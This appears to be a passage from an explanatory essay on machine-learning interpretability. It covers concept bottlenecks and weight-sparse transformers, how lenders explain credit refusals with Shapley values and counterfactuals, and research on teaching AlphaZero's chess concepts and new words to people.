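Even without leakage, a variable may not mean what its user thinks. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that interpretability depends on the person who receives the explanation. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients. Marconato and colleagues define alignment as a match between the machine's variables and the concepts a particular person understands, so that the person's names for those concepts can also be used for the variables.

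Disentanglement is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. Suppose a number depends only on the width of the joint space and is high when the space is either very narrow or very wide. The number is disentangled because no other factor changes it, but a radiologist who called it "narrowing" would misread the high values that come from wide spaces. Leakage also breaks alignment. If the score for bone spurs also changes with narrowing, it no longer depends on one concept. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, and therefore of alignment.

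Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn a similar idea into a test that compares two ways of reaching a grade. In the first, the grading network computes a grade from its ten numbers, and the result is translated into words. In the second, the ten numbers are translated into findings, and a doctor decides the grade from those. The grading network is interpretable to that doctor if both ways give the same answer for every input, and partly interpretable if they agree for only some.

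Trying every input is feasible only when there are few variables. An image of 100 black or white pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions, while ten yes/no findings have 1,024 combinations. Checking all 1,024 is enough only if the grade depends on nothing else. It isn't enough if a finding's score also carries other information about the X-ray, or if the grade also depends on an unnamed channel.

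### A bottleneck with 33,000 concepts

A language model needs a much larger set of named concepts than a model that grades knee X-rays. The company Guide Labs built such a set for Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe extracting over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and training an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept layer sits just before the model's final step. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from an unnamed remainder, so users can strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

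Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models trained for comparison, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. This is good evidence that naming factors need not reduce performance more as models grow, at least up to this size.

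However, the exact sum explains only the last step. It shows how much the concept "arthritis" raised a word's score, but not why the ordinary transformer below the concept layer activated that concept. The knee model similarly leaves unexplained how it gets from the pixels to the ten findings.

### Simpler wiring without names

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network's whole computation readable by limiting its connections instead of naming its factors. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

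For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activation. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The full circuit has nine connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Nobody trained the model to have a variable for the type of quotation mark, but the variable is easy to name.

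Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much stronger evidence for an explanation than finding a label that fits known examples.

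Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Each of three circuits took a researcher about a day to understand, and in harder tasks some neurons still had several functions.

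Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a weight-sparse model people could understand one weight at a time. A language model wrote a short rule for when a weight matters, such as after verbs of speech. The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule was right, keeping the weight in those places should restore most of the lost performance, and keeping it only in the other places should restore little. Rules passed reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of the OpenAI models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps considerably, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

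Ordinary models need much less compute than sparse ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

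*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once, instead of how many weights are nonzero. This restriction is milder and may have smaller drawbacks. Most of the model's neurons had a single recognisable meaning, and moderately widening the layers offset the loss in accuracy even when very few neurons were active.

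## Explaining to people: credit refusals and chess lessons

A doctor who uses the knee model already knows what a bone spur is, so no one has to explain the model's ten findings. Lenders explain refusals in a similar way, by reducing a scoring model to familiar factors such as income. But a model may also depend on something the person has no concept for. Researchers at Google DeepMind taught chess grandmasters new concepts of this kind, taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself.

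### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under the rule, as quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score.

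The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says that lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The rule sets no number, but the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Four is close to the number of items people can hold in mind at once, although the CFPB cites no research in the commentary.

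The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's time at the address was too short. Lenders can also use the CFPB's sample form, a checklist with entries such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided".

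In 2022, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), on the proper use of the sample forms, described notices as a way for people to understand a refusal and take steps to improve their credit status.

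The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

Regulation B still requires lenders to give applicants specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, but lenders no longer have the guidance that applied this duty to complex algorithms. The CFPB amended the regulation in a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns this duty. The rule removes a test for unintentional discrimination, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programs.

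### Compared with whom?

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from such a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant with people who barely passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Here is an invented example in which the two methods disagree:

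| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 35 | 36 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 55 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 15 points on income and 6 on credit history, so income is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with everyone, the applicant lost 20 points on income and 25 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Both are accurate contrastive explanations, but they use different comparisons. The first seems more useful to someone who wants to know what separated them from approval. If a notice doesn't state the comparison, the applicant has to guess which one was used.

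### Sharing out the difference

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there are no separate points to compare. Lenders and researchers often use Shapley values instead. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) made them popular in machine learning with a method called SHAP.

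The Shapley value calculation starts with a reference score, such as the average for applicants who barely passed. It then replaces the reference values with the applicant's own values, one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so a factor's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

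Suppose the reference score is 700 and the applicant's score is 630. Changing only the reference income to the applicant's would give a score of 680, and changing only the debts would give 690. Income lowers the score by 20 if it is changed first and by 60 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is −40. Debts lower it by 10 or 50, so their value is −30. The two values add up to −70, the difference between the two scores.

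For a scorecard that adds points, the order doesn't matter, and the Shapley values match the shortfalls that the commentary describes. For other models, the number of combinations doubles with each additional factor and exceeds a million with twenty factors, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

### Income and spending

Even exact Shapley values can give different reasons for the same score when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose people's card spending closely follows their income. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and take an applicant who is at −1 on both and whose debts cost another 1.5 points. Four models could score this applicant as follows:

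| Model, before debts | Income | Spending | Debts | Total | Effect of raising only income by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × income | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.5 | +2 |
| 2 × spending | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Income + spending | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −3.5 | +1 |
| 3 × income − spending | −3 | +1 | −1.5 | −3.5 | +3 |

The main reason is income in the first and last models, spending in the second and debts in the third. If income and spending differ by at most 0.05 for every applicant, the four models' scores differ by at most 0.15. The lender would then have little evidence for preferring any one model, and retraining on slightly different data could replace one with another. Each reason would be accurate for its own model, but an applicant who took it as a fact about their finances would be inferring too much from it.

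The last column shows that the models give different results once someone intervenes. A raise that left spending unchanged would help a great deal under the last model and not at all under the second. Past applications can't reveal this difference because the two inputs moved together in them.

A different version of the Shapley value makes the four explanations agree. The version in the table sets each factor separately, even if this creates unlikely combinations. The other version uses the expected score given only some of the applicant's values. Under the first model, learning only that someone spends little lowers the expected score by 2, because people who spend little usually earn little. This version therefore assigns −1 each to income and spending, and it does the same for the other three models.

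This agreement has a drawback, because the second version gives spending as a reason even for the first model, which never uses it. The commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors the lender actually scored, so a notice citing spending would be inaccurate.

Grouping the two inputs solves part of the problem. "Income and spending together" has a value of −2 in all four models, under both versions, so it doesn't change when the lender retrains the model. But it is less specific than "income", and the applicant can't learn from it which of the two to change. In the first two models, it also still includes an input that has no effect.

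### When methods disagree

Shapley values are only one way of attributing a score to its inputs. Some methods measure how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly, and others fit a simple model to the scores of similar cases. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six common methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, using several kinds of data, including records of German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, and whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

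Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom said they often encountered such disagreements. They had no agreed way to resolve them and tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method.

Two methods can disagree without either having failed, because they may answer different questions. Suppose a score rises with income up to $50,000 and then stays flat, and the average applicant earns $30,000. For someone who earns $80,000, a method based on small changes gives income no importance, since another dollar wouldn't change the score. The Shapley value for income is large and positive, since this person scores much higher than the average applicant. This becomes a problem when a lender can choose among such answers without telling the applicant which question each one addresses. A lender that preferred not to mention a particular factor could look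 for a method that ranked it fifth.

### A reason is not a remedy

A person who has been refused a loan will probably want to know what to change, and even a correct list of reasons may not help. The applicant with a score of 630 had Shapley values of −40 for income and −30 for debts. Bringing income alone to the reference level would raise the score to 690, and bringing debts alone there would raise it to 680. If the pass mark is 675, either change is enough. If it is 685, only the change in income works, and if it is 695, the applicant needs both. The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, so a notice based on them would also be the same.

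Some reasons also give the applicant nothing useful to do. An applicant can lengthen their time at an address only by waiting, and buying a newer car might add debts that lower the score further. Under the model that uses only spending, an applicant could even raise the score by spending more, which would make the loan harder to repay.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people about a small change that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they argue that a lender could do this without disclosing how the model works. This applicant's notice could state the income at which the lender would have approved the loan, with everything else unchanged.

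This is closer to what a refused applicant wants than a list of factors is. But there are usually several such changes, and "small" has to reflect what people can do. Staying another year at the same address takes less effort than getting a 20% raise, though each changes only one entry on the form. The advice also depends on the lender still using the same model when the applicant returns.

### Everything the model used

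Since a short list leaves so much out, a lender could try disclosing everything. Colorado will require some of this disclosure. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a state law, effective January 1, 2027, that requires banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. In December, PYMNTS reported in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) that the state's new rules also cover those two activities.

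A full list of data helps people find errors. Someone can notice that the list includes a debt they have already repaid, even if they don't know how much it counted. But the list doesn't show which data decided the case and which hardly mattered, so it can't replace the principal reasons.

A complete account of the decision would also have to include the model's computation. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe how to produce such an account for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. They intended the method for controllers of autonomous vehicles and other machines, but it works for any such network with several possible decisions.

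A ReLU neuron is active only when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so each neuron contributes one inequality. Together, the inequalities define a region of network inputs for which the same neurons are active. Within that region, each output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs.

Take a tiny network that decides on loans from income x and debt d, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It has two hidden neurons, and it approves a loan if this score is above 1:

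score = ReLU(x − d) − ReLU(d − 2)

An applicant has an income of $30,000 and debts of $25,000, so x = 3 and d = 2.5. Both neurons output 0.5, the score is 0, and the network refuses the loan. Both neurons are active whenever x is above d and d is above 2, and the score is then x − 2d + 2. The exact explanation of the refusal is therefore that the applicant's income is higher than their debts, their debts are above $20,000, and their income plus $20,000 is at most twice their debts. Anyone who meets all three conditions is refused for the same reason.

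The question "Why did it not approve?" has a shorter answer. Approval is possible while both neurons stay active, so only the last condition matters. With the same debts, the applicant would have needed an income above $40,000 to be approved.

When the other decision is impossible within the region, the method of Woods and colleagues switches neurons on or off, first one at a time and then in larger groups, until it finds a region where that decision is possible. The explanation is the set of conditions that differ between the two regions. In the worst case the search has to try all 2ⁿ combinations of n neurons, though Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice. The method finds the region that requires switching the fewest neurons, which may not be the easiest for the applicant to reach. For example, switching one neuron could require a huge raise when switching two might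 require only a small repayment.

The answers to "why?" quickly get long because the number of conditions tends to grow in proportion to the number of neurons, even after the method removes any condition that the others already imply. Each condition can also involve every input, so a network with 1,000 neurons and 20 inputs could need about 1,000 inequalities with 20 weights each. Listing the corners of the region instead works only for very few inputs. The length of that list wouldn't depend on the number of neurons, but a box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners.

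Woods and colleagues concede that their results are arguably not very satisfying, and they did not test them on users. Their explanations have no approximation error, unlike the dictionaries and attribution graphs used to explain language models, but they are still too long to use. For a model of this kind, asking "why not" helps more than any gain in accuracy would, because the explanation can then leave out every condition that the two outcomes share.

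### Teaching grandmasters

All these explanations use inputs that the applicant could read on the form. In chess, everyone can see where the pieces are, but strong players stand out by their ability to recognise patterns in them. In *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues looked for patterns that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, and then tried to teach those patterns to people.

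AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the network's activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activations along a worse one. They looked for a direction v in the space of activations that separates the two:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is an activation from the better line and z⁻ is the corresponding activation from the worse one. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours directions that involve few neurons. The search is contrastive because it finds what distinguishes a good plan from a particular alternative. It also needs no labels, so it isn't limited to ideas that chess players have already named.

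To find which directions were useful for teaching, the researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on positions that strongly expressed a concept, with the stronger version's choices as the answers, and then tested it on other positions with the same concept. A concept passed only if the training helped the student choose the stronger version's moves. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

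The researchers then applied a second filter, for novelty. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. If the human games worked just as well, the concept was probably familiar already. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both. "Novel" here is a statistical judgement that the pattern is less characteristic of the human games, so a few players might already know it.

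The students in the final test were four of the world's best chess players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles containing the concepts without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles with the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or definitions for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

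All four players did better in the last phase than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player solved so few puzzles that a single extra correct answer could account for the smallest gain. The lessons didn't always work. The paper discusses a concept that a player learned and one that a player failed to pick up.

The players improved on new positions, so they were not just remembering solutions. But the study had no comparison group that practised on positions without the concepts. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles, or from learning that AlphaZero tends to choose surprising moves and guessing accordingly. A comparison group given positions with equally surprising but unrelated solutions could have separated these possibilities. In the later published version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study a preliminary proof of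 concept. The study is reasonable evidence that the best players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show how often such teaching works or whether it would help weaker players.

Weaker players might need entirely different concepts. Been Kim, one of the researchers, draws on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). This zone is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone, so it differs between a grandmaster and a club player. An earlier version of AlphaZero is only a rough substitute for either, because it can process thousands of examples without fatigue and its mistakes may not resemble a person's.

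A player may also be able to solve a puzzle without being able to explain the solution. The players' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, but Newsroom America reports that it is hard to tell how fully. This may not matter to chess players, who only need to make good moves to win, but scientists would want to justify a method to their colleagues. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist understands, and he hopes that new tools could break them down into manageable parts.

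### New words

A concept that people can use but not name is hard to pass on. The AlphaZero paper raised the possibility that machine concepts would need new language, and Kim has since worked on this with language models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, so interpretability should include inventing words for those that only one side has. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, much like a proportional cause in Woodward's sense.

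The researchers add one new word to a model's vocabulary and train only its vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples pair instructions that contain the word with responses that show the concept the word should stand for, such as a certain length. After training, a user can put the word in a prompt like any other. In the researchers' first experiments, one new word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied.

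In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and two colleagues extended this to concepts such as flattery and wrong answers. They also asked the model what the new words meant. They checked a definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Natural-language autoencoders test a description in a similar way, by rebuilding the activation from it.

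Some of the definitions passed the test but would have misled a reader. The model offered synonyms that seem unrelated to the concept to a person but produced similar behaviour in the model. A word can therefore have the intended effect on a model even if the person and the model don't share its meaning. The experiments also mostly used concepts that people already had, such as flattery, because the researchers needed examples to train on. They show that one vector can carry a concept into a prompt, but they are weak evidence that people can learn a concept that only the machine had. Stronger evidence would require testing people, as the chess study did, and comparing a group that learns the word with one that practises without it.

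### Designing an explanation

The best way to explain a decision depends on who needs the explanation. A loan applicant has one application and little reason to study a lender's model, so it makes sense to use familiar factors. A loan officer sees hundreds of cases and could learn a new factor from examples, if the model had one worth learning. Suppose a model relied on a pattern in the timing of payments that nobody had a word for. Calling it "payment history" would be good enough for the applicant, but it would hide the pattern from the officer. It would also make it harder to notice if the pattern stood in for something the lender is not allowed to use.

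An explanation of a credit refusal should state who the applicant was compared with, because a different comparison can change the main reason. "Compared with people we only just accepted, your income lowered your score most" is one clause longer than "income" but much less ambiguous. The applicant also learns that the lender didn't compare them with an ideal customer.

Four reasons may be a sensible limit, but they can account for very different shares of a decision. Suppose 15 factors lower a score by 120 points in total. If the four largest account for 40, 25, 15 and 10 points, a notice listing them covers 75% of the loss. If the 15 factors are nearly equal, the four largest might cover only 30%, and correcting all four would leave most of the loss in place. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to state this share, so the two notices would look the same. Adding a line that gives the share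 could distinguish them. The figure would still depend on the attribution method and the comparison, and factors that raised the score would have to be counted separately so that they didn't cancel some of the losses.

People can feel that they understand an explanation without being able to use it, so a designer has to test it on a task. The designer could show applicants several changed versions of their application and ask which ones the lender would approve. Applicants would probably do badly if their notice listed only "income" and "debts", because they wouldn't know how much either had to change or whether changing one would be enough. Loan officers also need to notice when the model is wrong, and in the apartment-price experiment, seeing a model's weights made people worse at that. An explanation that helps applicants could therefore fail to help loan officers, so a lender would have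 to run a separate test for each group.
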